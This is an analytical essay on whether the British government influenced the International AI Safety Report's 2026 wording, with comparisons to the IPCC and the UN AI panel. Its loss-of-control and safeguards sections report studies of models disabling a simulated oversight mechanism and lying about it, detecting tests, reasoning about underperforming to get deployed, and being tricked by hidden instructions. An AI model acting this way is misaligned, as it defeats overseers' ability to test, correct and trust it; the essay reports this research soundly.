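The wording on weapons moved the other way. The 2025 report relied heavily on tests of OpenAI's o1 model, whose plans for reproducing known biological threats evaluators preferred to those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time. OpenAI raised its own rating of the model's biological risk from low to medium. A year later the evidence was more worrying in several respects:

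- OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses.
- Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released models with extra safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.
- Only 3% of 375 specialised biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards.

Yet the main statement in the 2026 section is only that AI can provide "detailed information". The First Key Update had been blunter, referring to AI capabilities "uplifting both biological and cyber threats". Uplift is the extra help AI gives someone compared with, for example, an internet search. By February, Bengio and colleagues called the evidence for uplift "mixed". One recent study had found substantial uplift on harmless tasks that stand in for steps in acquiring a weapon, but earlier studies, often with few participants, had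 found little or none.

In February 2025, the government listed biological and chemical weapons first among AISI's priorities. The report's section on these weapons uses more careful language than before, even though the evidence had become stronger. If security officials had shaped the text, firmer language would have been easiest to justify in this section.

### Loss of control

In January 2025 Bengio's team had little direct evidence on loss of control. They explained the risk largely through mathematical models and simple examples, such as a game-playing system that learned to go to a certain place when its developers wanted it to pick up a coin. The 2026 section has many more experiments with leading models. When researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements about it. The length of tasks that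 AI agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The evidence also includes AISI's tests of whether two models could carry out the steps needed to copy themselves to new computers. The models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on other steps were uneven.

Both editions state that existing AI systems cannot yet escape human control, and mention that some experts take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

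The summary of expert opinion became milder, however. In 2025 it described three groups: people who thought loss of control implausible, people who thought it likely, and people who gave it a modest probability but worried about its severity. In 2026 it described only two, those who find it implausible and those who think it "sufficiently likely" to deserve attention. The 2025 executive summary also discussed the likelihood "within the next several years", a time frame the 2026 summary omits. The 2026 section no longer mentions a public statement on the risk of extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

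New research does not readily explain these changes. The new experiments mostly showed models behaving in more worrying ways, so one might have expected the summary to keep mentioning the group that considered loss of control likely. The milder version was convenient for ministers who were postponing an AI law, but it may equally reflect the two new lead writers' preferences or an attempt to describe a wide range of opinion in one sentence.

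Other passages in the section were less convenient for the government. Bengio and colleagues list whether to have rules on what AI systems may access and do in sensitive settings as one of the decisions facing policymakers. They also regret that nobody can yet say at what point the danger would justify "mandatory mitigation". Ministers left loss of control off their public list of AISI's priorities in February 2025, but the report kept the subject prominent. Burnham's warning to MPs in November 2026 was closer to this section than anything the government had said while the report was being written.

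### Jobs

A government that wants faster AI adoption has an interest in good news about employment, and the 2026 report contained some. In 2025 Bengio's team warned that if AI came to outperform people at many complex tasks, the effects "would likely be profound", with many workers losing jobs or wages. The 2026 edition still covers that possibility, but its summary puts more weight on what has happened so far. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment.

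Those studies are enough to explain the calmer tone. The section also includes findings that were awkward for Britain in particular. It twice mentions a British study which found that companies highly exposed to AI were hiring more slowly, especially for junior jobs. It also cites American data showing that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

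The possible decline in jobs for young people became more prominent during the drafting period. In October, the highlights of Bengio's First Key Update mentioned only that effects on the labour market as a whole "remain limited", and the possible decline appeared only in the main text. By February, the executive summary mentioned early-career workers.

One change of framing does resemble the government's language. The 2025 report described policymakers' task as finding flexible policies, dealing with inequality and supporting people who lost their jobs. The 2026 report described it as "enabling productivity benefits" without serious harm to workers. But the same section also proposes slower deployment as one way to give workers time to adapt, whereas the AI Opportunities Action Plan called for faster deployment.

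### Open-weight models

The basic warning about open-weight models hardly changed, because a developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Most of the new evidence came in the Second Key Update of November 2025, which estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Researchers had tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others could undo this by training the model on fewer than 100 examples. Modified open image generators had also become the most common tools for making sexual abuse images of children with AI.

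That last finding closely fitted the government's agenda, since AISI had just set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. But it was also so well documented that a report on misuse could hardly have left it out. Both full editions balance the risks of open models against their benefits for research and for people with few resources.

Warnings about open models do little harm to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their leading products are closed. The report's statements about these companies' safeguards and promises are a better test of whether it is lenient toward the government's partners.

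### Weak safeguards, recognisable tests and voluntary promises

In 2025, British policy on the most capable models relied on companies to build safeguards and on AISI to test models before release, both by agreement and without a new law. Bengio and colleagues and the two Key Updates cast doubt on the safeguards, the testing and the reliance on agreement.

The Second Key Update has the clearest figures on safeguards. Attackers who tried to trick a model with hidden or misleading instructions succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. A chart shows the results by company, including all three of the government's partners. Success rates had been falling, which helps to explain why the wording became gentler between the full editions. In 2025, Bengio's team wrote that no method could "reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". The 2026 executive summary describes safeguards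 as "improving" but with "significant limitations", and omits the attackers' success rate. Readers who saw only the two summaries might have thought the problem was closer to being solved than it was.

The warning about testing became stronger each time. In January 2025, Bengio's team treated the possibility that a model might behave well only while being watched as mostly theoretical. The First Key Update cited a small number of studies in which models had detected a test and produced misleading results, and stressed that these were laboratory experiments. By February 2026 it had "become more common" for models to tell tests from real use, and the team warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. In one example, the o3 model's written reasoning included the idea of deliberately performing badly so that it would be deployed.

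The finding that pre-release tests are increasingly unreliable is some of the best evidence in the text against deference to the host. Testing models before release is AISI's main task, and its own staff were helping to run the report. The finding was not entirely against AISI's interests, since an institute can use such a result to ask for a larger budget. It was still uncomfortable for ministers who relied on the tests in place of a law.

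The passages on voluntary commitments are similarly frank. The Second Key Update reports that 12 companies had published plans for managing severe risks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. It also cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, and had done worst at protecting their models from theft. The update came out four months after the government signed its memorandum with OpenAI. Section 3.1 of the 2026 report adds that there is "limited evidence" on whether common voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

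The reports barely mention Britain among the governments that have gone further. The Second Key Update mentions new frameworks from the EU, China, South Korea and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It also mentions a G7 reporting scheme, the only one of these with British involvement. The 2026 report lists China, the EU and the United States as examples of places that have begun to require or encourage more disclosure. If the British government had controlled the text, it could easily have added a sentence about Bletchley or AISI.

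### Where the wording moved toward the government

The clearest sign of movement toward a growth agenda is in the report's passage on the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks comes slowly, so governments may act too early or too late. The dilemma is central to both full editions, but the second describes its two sides differently from the first.

| | Cost of acting too early | Cost of waiting |
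|---|---|---|
| 2025 report | Measures may be "ineffective or unnecessary" | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation may become "impossible" |
| 2026 report | Measures may be "ineffective or even harmful" | Society may be "vulnerable" |

The new wording makes acting early look somewhat worse and waiting somewhat less bad. Britain was delaying its AI bill throughout the period when the wording changed. The Safety Report cites no study for the claim that early measures could do harm, though its section on cyberattacks supplies a possible example. If developers make models refuse all questions about hacking, they also hinder the people who defend computer networks. But Bengio's team had already made much the same point in 2025 about restricting research, so it does not really explain the new wording.

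Two smaller changes point in the same direction. The opening pages of the 2025 report twice mention methods of managing risk that companies can use "and regulators can require". The 2026 executive summary has no such phrase, although it notes that a few countries are turning some practices into law. It also gives a new reason for managing risks, which is that misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption". The 2025 report had argued only that people need good risk management to enjoy AI's benefits safely. British ministers had been linking safety to trust and adoption for at least a year.

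These changes affect a handful of phrases in a long report, and the text around them is mostly about harm. Anyone who compares two documents of this length will find some phrases that changed in a suspicious direction by chance. The change to the evidence dilemma deserves more weight than the others because the idea is prominent and bears directly on whether a government should pass a law now or later.

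### The Key Updates as a preview

The two Key Updates show that the emphasis of the 2026 report was in place months before publication. The First Key Update covers biological risks, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs, and the difficulty of monitoring and controlling AI. All five reappear in the 2026 risk chapter, with companions in the new section on human autonomy. The update has no section on any of the six topics that lost theirs in the 2026 report. Bengio's team said it had chosen areas with significant new evidence, which is a reasonable way to plan a short update. Readers in October therefore could not have known that the next full edition would drop those six sections.

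The Second Key Update also covers layers of safeguards, open models and company frameworks, which later appear in the chapter on risk management. The two updates show no sign of a late change of direction in London or anywhere else. If the host influenced the choice of topics, it most likely did so before October 2025.

Their figures don't always match those of the full report, which can mislead. In October, the best systems could complete programming tasks that would take a person over two hours. In February, the figure was about half an hour. The October figure counts tasks on which a system succeeds half the time, while the February figure counts only tasks it completes "reliably". Bengio and colleagues also applied this stricter measure to the previous year, and it shows a rise from under ten minutes to about half an hour.

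Neither update has a foreword by a minister, and Bengio introduces both alone. Both updates discuss biological uplift and the failure rate of safeguards more bluntly than the 2026 report does, although they carry the same mark of British state ownership.

### Three British forewords

The ministers' forewords changed much more than the scientific findings did. Michelle Donelan, the Conservative Secretary of State who introduced the interim report in 2024, presented it as a result of the Bletchley summit. She wrote about risks, gaps in knowledge and the need for further research, and treated AI's benefits as something that safe development would make possible.

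Peter Kyle wrote the 2025 foreword with Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI. They began with the opportunities "to grow our economies, modernise our public services, and improve lives", and called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation". They also wanted countries to "master the risks of AI" together, and argued that nobody would adopt the technology without safety, because "safety brings trust!" They acknowledged that experts still disagreed about where AI was heading.

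Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for AI and Online Safety, who ranked below the Secretary of State, wrote the British foreword in 2026. It does not contain the word "risk", although the 200 pages that follow are mostly about what could go wrong. "Safety" occurs only in the report's name and Narayan's job title. Narayan wrote that the world needed a shared understanding of AI's capabilities, which would "build trust, enable adoption" and lead to prosperity. The foreword describes AISI as one of the institutions that "drive innovative AI research forward" and ends with a promise of "security, opportunity and growth".

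The foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, is on the following page and is closer to the report's contents. He also wanted innovation and fair access to computing power, but wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature" and had significant gaps in evidence. The British minister did not make this point, which is an accurate summary of the third chapter.

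Vaishnaw still listed "concentration of power" among the report's subjects, although the report no longer had a section on it. Several shorter passages could explain this. Bengio and colleagues warn that many industries depend on a few models, and that almost nine in ten of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States or China. They discuss the possibility that a small group could secretly tamper with a powerful model to gain influence, and mention that AI may shift income from workers to company owners. Still, the mismatch suggests that nobody at the secretariat checked the minister's list against the table of contents, or that nobody felt able to correct it.

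The scientists' text took little from the British forewords. Apart from the sentence on trust and adoption and the new framing of the labour market, it has little of Narayan's language. In his own foreword, Bengio wrote of "daunting challenges". The difference between the minister's foreword and the rest of the report is reassuring about the independence of the scientific wording. It also suggests that ministers might not have needed to interfere with the findings, because they could put their own message at the front of an uncomfortable report.

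### What a comparison of texts cannot detect

Comparing published editions is biased toward finding independence, because readers can see the awkward sentences that were published but not any that were removed beforehand. The drafts are not public, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the passage on voluntary promises is the strongest version the writers produced or a mild one left after several rounds of comments.

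The published text doesn't show why Britain is absent from the lists of governments with new AI rules. The omission could be an honest account, since Britain had passed no such law. But an earlier draft could also have mentioned the promised British bill and its repeated delays, then dropped them when a reviewer objected that this was politics. Even the drafts would not reveal everything, because a writer who expects an objection may never put the sentence down.

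The method also cannot show who caused a change. Between the two full editions, Britain's policy shifted, but the project also got new lead writers, more than half of the earlier writers left, and the United States withdrew its support. Any of these could have led to milder wording on loss of control or more concern about acting too early. American officials had at least as much reason as British ones to want both changes.

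Outsiders could partly solve this problem by comparing the report with the research available by December 2025, when the writers stopped collecting evidence. If the writers had ignored a well-known study that embarrassed Britain, outsiders could notice the omission without seeing a draft. The writers did include one such study, the British one on junior hiring. A thorough check would need specialists in each field to list the important studies independently and then look for what was missing. The most direct test would be for Bengio's office to release the consolidated draft that went to the panel, so that readers could compare its passages on the evidence dilemma and loss of control with the published ones.

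## What contributors and outside critics have said

More than a hundred people have seen at least part of a draft of the report, and some have talked about the work in forewords, interviews and panel discussions. Nobody appears to have publicly accused British officials of changing the text. Outside critics have raised many objections, mostly to the Chair's other roles or to the way AI safety researchers think, and only occasionally to Britain's involvement.

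### What Bengio has said

The clearest testimony is a sentence in Bengio's forewords to the interim and 2025 reports, which records the British government's promise of "complete independence". Bengio did not state in that sentence that the government had kept its promise. But he repeated it word for word in January 2025, after more than a year of working with the secretariat, and could easily have dropped it if officials had broken the promise by then.

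He did drop it from the 2026 foreword. His other remarks from that month don't suggest a quarrel. On 20 February he shared a stage at the Delhi summit with Adam Beaumont, AISI's director, and said he was committed to supporting further reports of this kind, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). This is only slightly reassuring, since a Chair who had fallen out with the report's host might still have been polite in front of Beaumont.

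Bengio has also praised the officials on his own website, where the ministry had no say. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post about the interim report, he thanked an "incredibly well organized, agile and thoughtful secretariat". The interim report named only one secretariat member from Mila, so most of the praise probably went to British civil servants.

Bengio has started to suggest going beyond Britain's terms for the report, which ban policy recommendations. In Delhi he called the ban "a great mandate that we started from", but proposed an extra step between the science and the political decision, in which scientists, economists and social scientists would set out reasonable options, including doing nothing, and the likely consequences of each. Ministers who were postponing an AI law might find such a list uncomfortable, because delay would appear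 on it as a choice with consequences. AISI's director was sitting beside Bengio when he made the proposal, so he evidently felt free to question Britain's terms, at least mildly.

### What other contributors have said

At the same session, Beaumont called the report "objective" and "independent" and thanked AISI's staff for supporting the secretariat. He runs the institute whose conduct is in question, so his opinion is weak evidence of the report's independence.

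Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science official, has been a senior adviser on all three editions. In Delhi she said she stayed involved because the report, under Bengio, was "attentive to a broader set of risks". She mentioned manipulation, job losses and people's loss of control over their own decisions, and thought a wrong diagnosis by a medical AI system was in some ways as important as a biological risk.

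This was odd praise for an edition that had just dropped six topics and whose part on systemic risks had shrunk from six sections to two. Nelson may have thought the two remaining sections were enough, or she may have been thinking of the whole series. Either way, she was an adviser who cared about breadth, and she did not use this good opportunity to criticize the cuts.

Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who wrote for both full editions, said the project's value lay in showing a consensus among experts with "wildly different opinions" (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*). He also found it helpful that the report set out where experts disagreed, because those areas often need more research.

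Former members of the secretariat have said very little. Claire Dennis, one of two main authors on the 2024 paper by Pouget and colleagues, comes closest to an exception. It is unclear whether she had joined AISI when she wrote the paper, so it may not reflect inside knowledge.

### What the silence is worth

Contributors have several reasons to keep quiet. Mila pays the writers and needs a new British contract for each edition, and an invitation to contribute is good for a researcher's reputation. The writers' contracts are not public, so it is unclear whether they restrict what writers can say about the drafting. British civil servants have a general duty of confidentiality.

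Most writers also know only part of the process. Stephen Casper, for example, would have noticed a strange change in his section on technical safeguards, but had much less reason to notice one in the section on jobs. Even in their own sections, writers may not know where a change came from. If a lead writer asks for a milder sentence, the request might reflect the lead writer's own judgement, a reviewer's comment or an official's suggestion.

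The silence of the 15 writers who left after the 2025 report is more informative, because they had no place on the next edition to lose. They include Deborah Raji, who has made a career of publicly criticising powerful technology companies. If an official had rewritten a section against its writer's wishes, one of these writers would probably have complained by now. The silence of the 24 senior advisers on the 2026 report is also informative, because they reviewed the consolidated draft and could have compared it with the published text.

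Their silence is therefore fairly good evidence against crude interference, such as an official deleting a finding late in the process, but much weaker evidence against early influence. If officials advised Bengio to narrow the scope in the spring of 2025, most contributors would not have been present, and those who were might have regarded it as ordinary advice. An accusation in a closed forum or on an obscure blog could also have gone unnoticed.

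### Criticism of the host

Pouget and colleagues criticized Britain most directly, writing that its government had "unilaterally established the procedures" for the report and given the Chair full editorial control. This seems to conflict with the government's claim, on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that the Chair and the panel agreed the rules, unless the panel accepted a British draft.

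Pouget and colleagues mainly criticised the process for not being inclusive enough. They thought that other countries had too little say, and noted that only a few dozen, most of them rich, had taken part. They did not accuse Britain of having too much say over the text. The rule that makes the Chair powerful worries governments outside the process because Britain picked the Chair, but it also lets the Chair refuse British requests, which matters to the report's writers.

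Pouget and colleagues regarded these limits as unavoidable compromises in a new and urgent project. They wanted Britain to carry on until a permanent host was ready to take over, and suggested three candidates: the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that represents scientific organisations. None of them had taken over by the time the 2026 report came out, and a permanent host was still only promised.

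Britain's role also affects how outsiders see the report. Ali called it a "U.K. government report" when writing for the Princeton school where Kapoor and two of the 2025 report's senior advisers worked. If the contributors' own university describes it that way, foreign officials may well do the same.

### The Chair's opinions

Bengio often expresses strong views on AI in public. Xinhua reported that in July 2026, as co-chair of the UN panel, he said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. He told Transformer in February that an international agreement on AI was in countries' rational interest, and compared it to managing nuclear risks. He made that argument as a researcher, and the interviewer noted that he was not speaking as Chair.

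A critic could reasonably doubt that anyone can keep the two roles separate while also making the final decisions on scope, writers and wording. Bengio has partly conceded this. In Delhi he said of personal bias, "I am. Everyone is", and argued that scientists therefore need a group of people who can catch each other's unsupported claims.

The report's advisers include people who disagree with Bengio, its chair. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has been a senior adviser on all three editions. He and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter and later a book about exaggerated claims for AI. In a 2023 Semafor interview, *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil*, they explained why they were confident that AI did not pose an existential risk. Gaël Varoquaux, another adviser on all three editions, co-wrote a paper disputing the assumption that bigger AI models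 are better. Other advisers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, share many of Bengio's fears.

At least one sceptic, Kapoor, had real influence on a section. He led the work on open-weight models for the 2025 report and argued that it should consider their "marginal risk", meaning the danger they add to what existing technology makes possible. He told Ali about a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had shown that malicious users could get help with a biological weapon from a language model. Kapoor said all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. It is less clear whether he or Narayanan affected the section on loss of control, where they probably disagree with Bengio most.

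Bengio's opinions do not align the report with a government that wants growth. If anything, such a government would find it hard to work with a Chair who fears catastrophe. His opinions fit better with a government that cares about severe security risks, but he held them before British policy changed.

### British money for LawZero

Bengio's own safety organisation, LawZero, received money from the host, which raises a more serious question about the report's independence. The 2025 report does not list LawZero among his affiliations, but the Second Key Update, which he and his team published in November 2025, does.

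*One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), a commentator's post on Bengio's overlapping roles, describes his ties to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by AISI. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million from government, industry and charitable donors and was supporting 60 projects. Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, with a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months, almost as much as DSIT's £720,000 contract with Mila. He had also joined the fund's advisory board in July 2025.

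According to Kahl, the government gave the size of the grant in answer to a question in the House of Lords. It said that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions", and the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. The government did not say what interests the board's members had declared or whether any of them had stepped aside, although the question had asked about both. The fund published its first call for applications on the day the government announced the board, so it is unclear whether the members had helped to design the call.

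The government also said little about the conflict-of-interest assessment for the Mila contract. A minister told the Lords that the law required only confirmation that it had been done. Kahl describes all this as "questions for the institution, not allegations against the scientist", which seems fair.

Kahl focuses on how institutions check an expert's many roles, but the timing also matters for the report's independence. The call for applications came out in July 2025, and the fund had chosen its projects by February 2026. Bengio's team wrote most of the 2026 report between those dates. As Chair, Bengio was therefore probably settling the text while his organisation waited for a funding decision from the institute that housed much of his secretariat.

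There is no evidence that anyone connected the two. Still, this is a conflict of interest even if it changed nothing, and the report should have disclosed it. The contributors' page mentions neither the application nor the grant.

LawZero also gives Bengio a possible bias unrelated to Britain. An organisation trying to build safer AI benefits when people believe existing safety methods are inadequate. This bias would push the report toward alarm, and so away from a growth agenda.

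Bengio's other posts may make him less dependent on the British government. Kahl notes that Bengio sits on the EU's scientific panel on AI and chairs the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute. His UN role has also drawn criticism. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies, though that panel and its funding are separate from the Report.

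### Criticism of the field

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) is the most detailed outside critique. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, responded to the 2025 report within a week. His main argument is that AI safety researchers look for safety inside the model, whereas system safety, an older engineering discipline, treats it as a property of the whole arrangement of software, people, procedures and organisations.

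Dobbe uses two examples to distinguish safety from reliability. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do great harm if the people who control it use it against a minority. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. A report that concentrates on making models' outputs more reliable would miss both the danger of such misuse and the precautions that protect the aircraft.

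Dobbe also objects to calling the results of malfunctions "unintended harm". Users may not intend or expect the harm, but developers can foresee it once they know that a model malfunctions in a certain way. The report's emphasis on users' intentions could therefore shift responsibility away from the companies.

Dobbe attributes the report's technical focus to the dominance of computer scientists and software engineers in the field, which Britain did not create. Dobbe also found no explanation of how the writers had chosen the risks or whether the list was complete. This complaint bears more directly on Britain because the rules allowed British officials to advise the Chair on scope. Without an explanation, the list is harder to defend against suspicion of British influence.

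Nobody from the project appears to have published a reply, but the next edition changed in ways that partly answer the critique. The chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" was renamed "Risk management" and now also covers institutions and societal resilience. Shalaleh Rismani, who had co-written a paper with Dobbe on hazards in AI systems, became one of the core writers, and Dobbe was an informal reviewer. Their involvement suggests that the project was not trying to avoid criticism.

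### Present harms, tone and company evidence

Another common complaint is that AI safety researchers care too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harm. Kapoor told Ali that the debate had shifted toward speculation and existential risk, but he made an exception for the report, which he considered an important overview of the evidence. In Delhi, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, warned that policymakers might lose interest if the discussion felt too theoretical. Almost all of those she met were upset about harmful AI-generated images. In its 2024 dissent, Ireland had similarly asked for more on human rights and society.

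In his post on the interim report, Bengio stressed that it took a broad view of safety, from biased output to loss of control. That was a good reply in 2024 to criticism of the report's emphasis on frontier risks, but the 2026 cuts weakened it. Dobbe had credited the 2025 report with a scope that reflected a wider concern with "planetary crises", and the next edition dropped the section on the environment. The criticism is relevant to British influence in one respect, because the emphasis on frontier risks goes back to the Bletchley summit, though the summit came before Britain's turn toward growth and security.

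The complaints about tone contradict each other. The Irish panel member thought the interim report too negative, while Dobbe thought the 2025 report drew too mild a conclusion from its own findings. Dobbe argued that if the best technical methods have serious limits, policymakers should be alarmed and consider simpler systems for many safety-critical uses. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the chief scientist of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, as calling the interim report "brave and insightful". This was not really an outside opinion, though, because CSIRO had supplied Australia's member of the advisory panel.

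In Delhi, Bengio said that scientists "should not make a claim that could be false", especially when policymakers will use it. A team that follows this rule strictly will state what it can prove and understate dangers that are plausible but uncertain. This could explain the milder wording on weapons and loss of control in the 2026 report, even if British officials had no influence on it.

Critics also worry about evidence from AI companies. Tech Policy Press raised this concern about the UN panel's report, and the same concern applies to Bengio's. His note on the o3 model in the 2025 report relied on early results shared by OpenAI, and he warned that there was no public information yet about the model's real-world capabilities. Some of the 2026 report's evidence on cyberattacks also comes from the companies' own security analyses.

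Pouget and colleagues saw a problem in the interim report's use of only published sources, because much of the best information about advanced models is confidential and belongs to the developers. They also warned that companies' legal and commercial interests could influence what the companies chose to share. Asterisks in the reference list mark sources that come from companies, but do not correct for any bias in them.

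Using less company evidence would not necessarily make the report more independent of Britain, because the writers might then have to rely more on AISI, the report's host. AISI is one of the few organisations outside the companies that can test the most capable models before release.

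## How other scientific panels are protected from their sponsors

Most bodies that review science for governments rely on governments for money, staff or appointments. It is less common for one government to appoint the chair, pay the writers, supply much of the office and own the text, as the British government does for the report. The table compares the report with the UN panel and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the British government cited as a model for the report.

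| Question | International AI Safety Report | IPCC | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the chair? | British ministers | Member governments, by election | The panel's 40 members, by election |
| Who sets the scope? | The Chair | Governments, which approve the outline of each report | The General Assembly in broad terms, then the panel |
| Who decides the wording? | The Chair | Scientists for the chapters, governments for the summary | The panel |
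| Who pays? | Mostly Britain | Many governments | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Who publishes? | The Chair's office, though Britain owns the text | The IPCC, once governments have accepted the report | The UN, in time for a meeting of governments |

No government can veto the wording of the AI report, while every government in the IPCC has something close to a veto over the wording of that panel's reports. But a British minister can let Bengio's term and budget run out, and no single government could do that to the whole IPCC.

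### The climate panel

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988, and almost every government has taken part. Its authors are unpaid scientists who spend years assessing the published research. After finishing a volume, they meet government delegates for about a week to agree the summary for policymakers, line by line. Delegates decide by consensus, so one determined country can hold up a sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that contradicts their chapters. A government can therefore remove an accurate sentence much more easily than it can insert a false one.

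In 2014, government delegates deleted almost three quarters of the text on international cooperation from a summary on cutting emissions, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on that subject. He complained in a public letter that they did so because each passage made some government uncomfortable. They could not change the chapter itself in the same way, but far fewer people read the chapters.

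The AI report is much better protected from government objections than the IPCC's reports are. When the United States disliked the 2026 edition, it could only withhold its support, and Bengio published the report anyway. At the IPCC, American delegates could have objected to individual sentences throughout the week-long approval session. In Tech Policy Press, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University call this approval process, rather than funding, the most serious problem for the IPCC's independence.

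Still, the IPCC's funding has weak points. Each of its three working groups has a technical support unit, a small staff that organises the authors' meetings, handles review comments and helps edit the drafts. These units are the closest equivalent to the AI report's secretariat. The government of the group's co-chair from a richer country usually pays most of the unit's costs. British public money supported the unit at Imperial College London that served the working group on emissions during the last assessment.

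In February 2025, NASA ended its contract for the unit serving the same group in the current assessment. The Trump administration also kept the American co-chair, who was NASA's chief scientist, from attending a planning meeting in China. A British government unhappy with the AI report could do much the same to the secretariat and the Mila contract. The damage would be greater than at the IPCC, where the other two groups had units with different funders and could carry on.

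Governments have also replaced an IPCC chair. In 2001 a lobbyist for ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether Robert Watson, the American atmospheric chemist who chaired the panel, could be replaced. The Bush administration backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49 in April 2002. An election among governments does not guarantee scientific independence, but the administration needed dozens of other countries to vote with it, in public view. A British minister who wanted a different Chair for the AI report would need only to let Bengio's appointment lapse.

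The IPCC is far more open about its drafts than the AI report is. After a volume comes out, the IPCC publishes the earlier drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies. The 2021 volume on the physical science received more than 78,000 comments. If a British official had asked for a milder sentence in a chapter, a reader could look up the request and see whether the authors agreed. The press is excluded from the week of negotiation over the summary, but an independent reporting service, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, publishes accounts of who argued for what. Nobody outside the AI report's project can check its drafting in either way.

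The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an error about Himalayan glaciers led to an outside review of its procedures. As Tucker and colleagues describe it, individuals make confidential disclosures, which a standing committee reviews. Readers never see the forms, which is a weakness, but someone other than the scientist and their employer is responsible for looking at them. The AI report has no publicly known committee of this kind.

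British ministers have preferred to compare the two bodies on speed. *AI Seoul Summit*, Parallel Parliament's copy of a May 2024 statement to the Commons, records a minister praising the interim report for taking six months when IPCC reports take five to seven years. Speed matters for a technology that changes every few months, but the week governments spend approving the IPCC's summary accounts for little of the difference. The IPCC spends most of the time agreeing outlines, choosing hundreds of authors and reviewing a vast literature several times. Bengio's team could publish its review comments, or set up a committee on conflicts of interest, without adopting the IPCC's timetable or letting governments edit the summary.

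Government control can cause delay in another way. At several meetings in 2024 and 2025, the IPCC's member governments failed to agree on when the next main reports should appear. Some wanted them in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris agreement, while others wanted more time.

### The UN panel and its critics

Governments do not formally approve the UN panel's reports. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40, with no more than two of any nationality, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity, whereas officials on the AI report's Expert Advisory Panel comment as their governments' nominees.

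At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and co-founded the news site Rappler. British ministers could end Bengio's appointment to lead the AI report, because a British minister chose him for it, but they could not remove him from a post to which the panel's members elected him. Sharing that post with Ressa also gives the panel some protection against his personal biases that the AI report lacks, because he alone has the final say on the report.

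The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July. A week later, Tucker and colleagues argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence from industry or states. They stressed that they had found no evidence of capture, but objected that readers had no way to check for it.

The report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group that eBay's founder set up. It does not give amounts or conditions, or distinguish cash from help in kind. Tucker and colleagues found it awkward that a body worried about the concentration of AI power in rich countries and companies should rely on three rich governments and a technology fortune.

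The critique also notes that the United Nations requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, but that the report contained no individual declarations. Readers therefore know about the requirement but not what anyone declared or what was done about it, and readers of the AI report are in much the same position.

The UN panel's secretariat sits in the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other UN agencies. Gill also held the UN's seat on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition of the AI report. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but that its role includes "substantive support" when the panel asks for it.

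Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings. Formally they can't, since the UN's position is that findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This protection is about as strong as the Chair's final say over the AI report. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the General Assembly could change the panel's mandate, and governments could push for that at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to the panel.

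Disagreement inside the panel is also hard to see, because the members record only that none of them endorses every point. Tucker and colleagues expected a panel of forty people from different disciplines and regions to have open disputes and to explain how it settled them.

Critics of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI asked why it gave so much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the everyday harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research of some prominent members. The British government did not choose those members and is not among the named funders. The web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report* also describes a problem very like the "evidence dilemma" in the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio and others worked on both reports. The International AI Safety Report's emphasis on frontier risk could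 therefore have arisen without British influence, though British officials may still have encouraged it.

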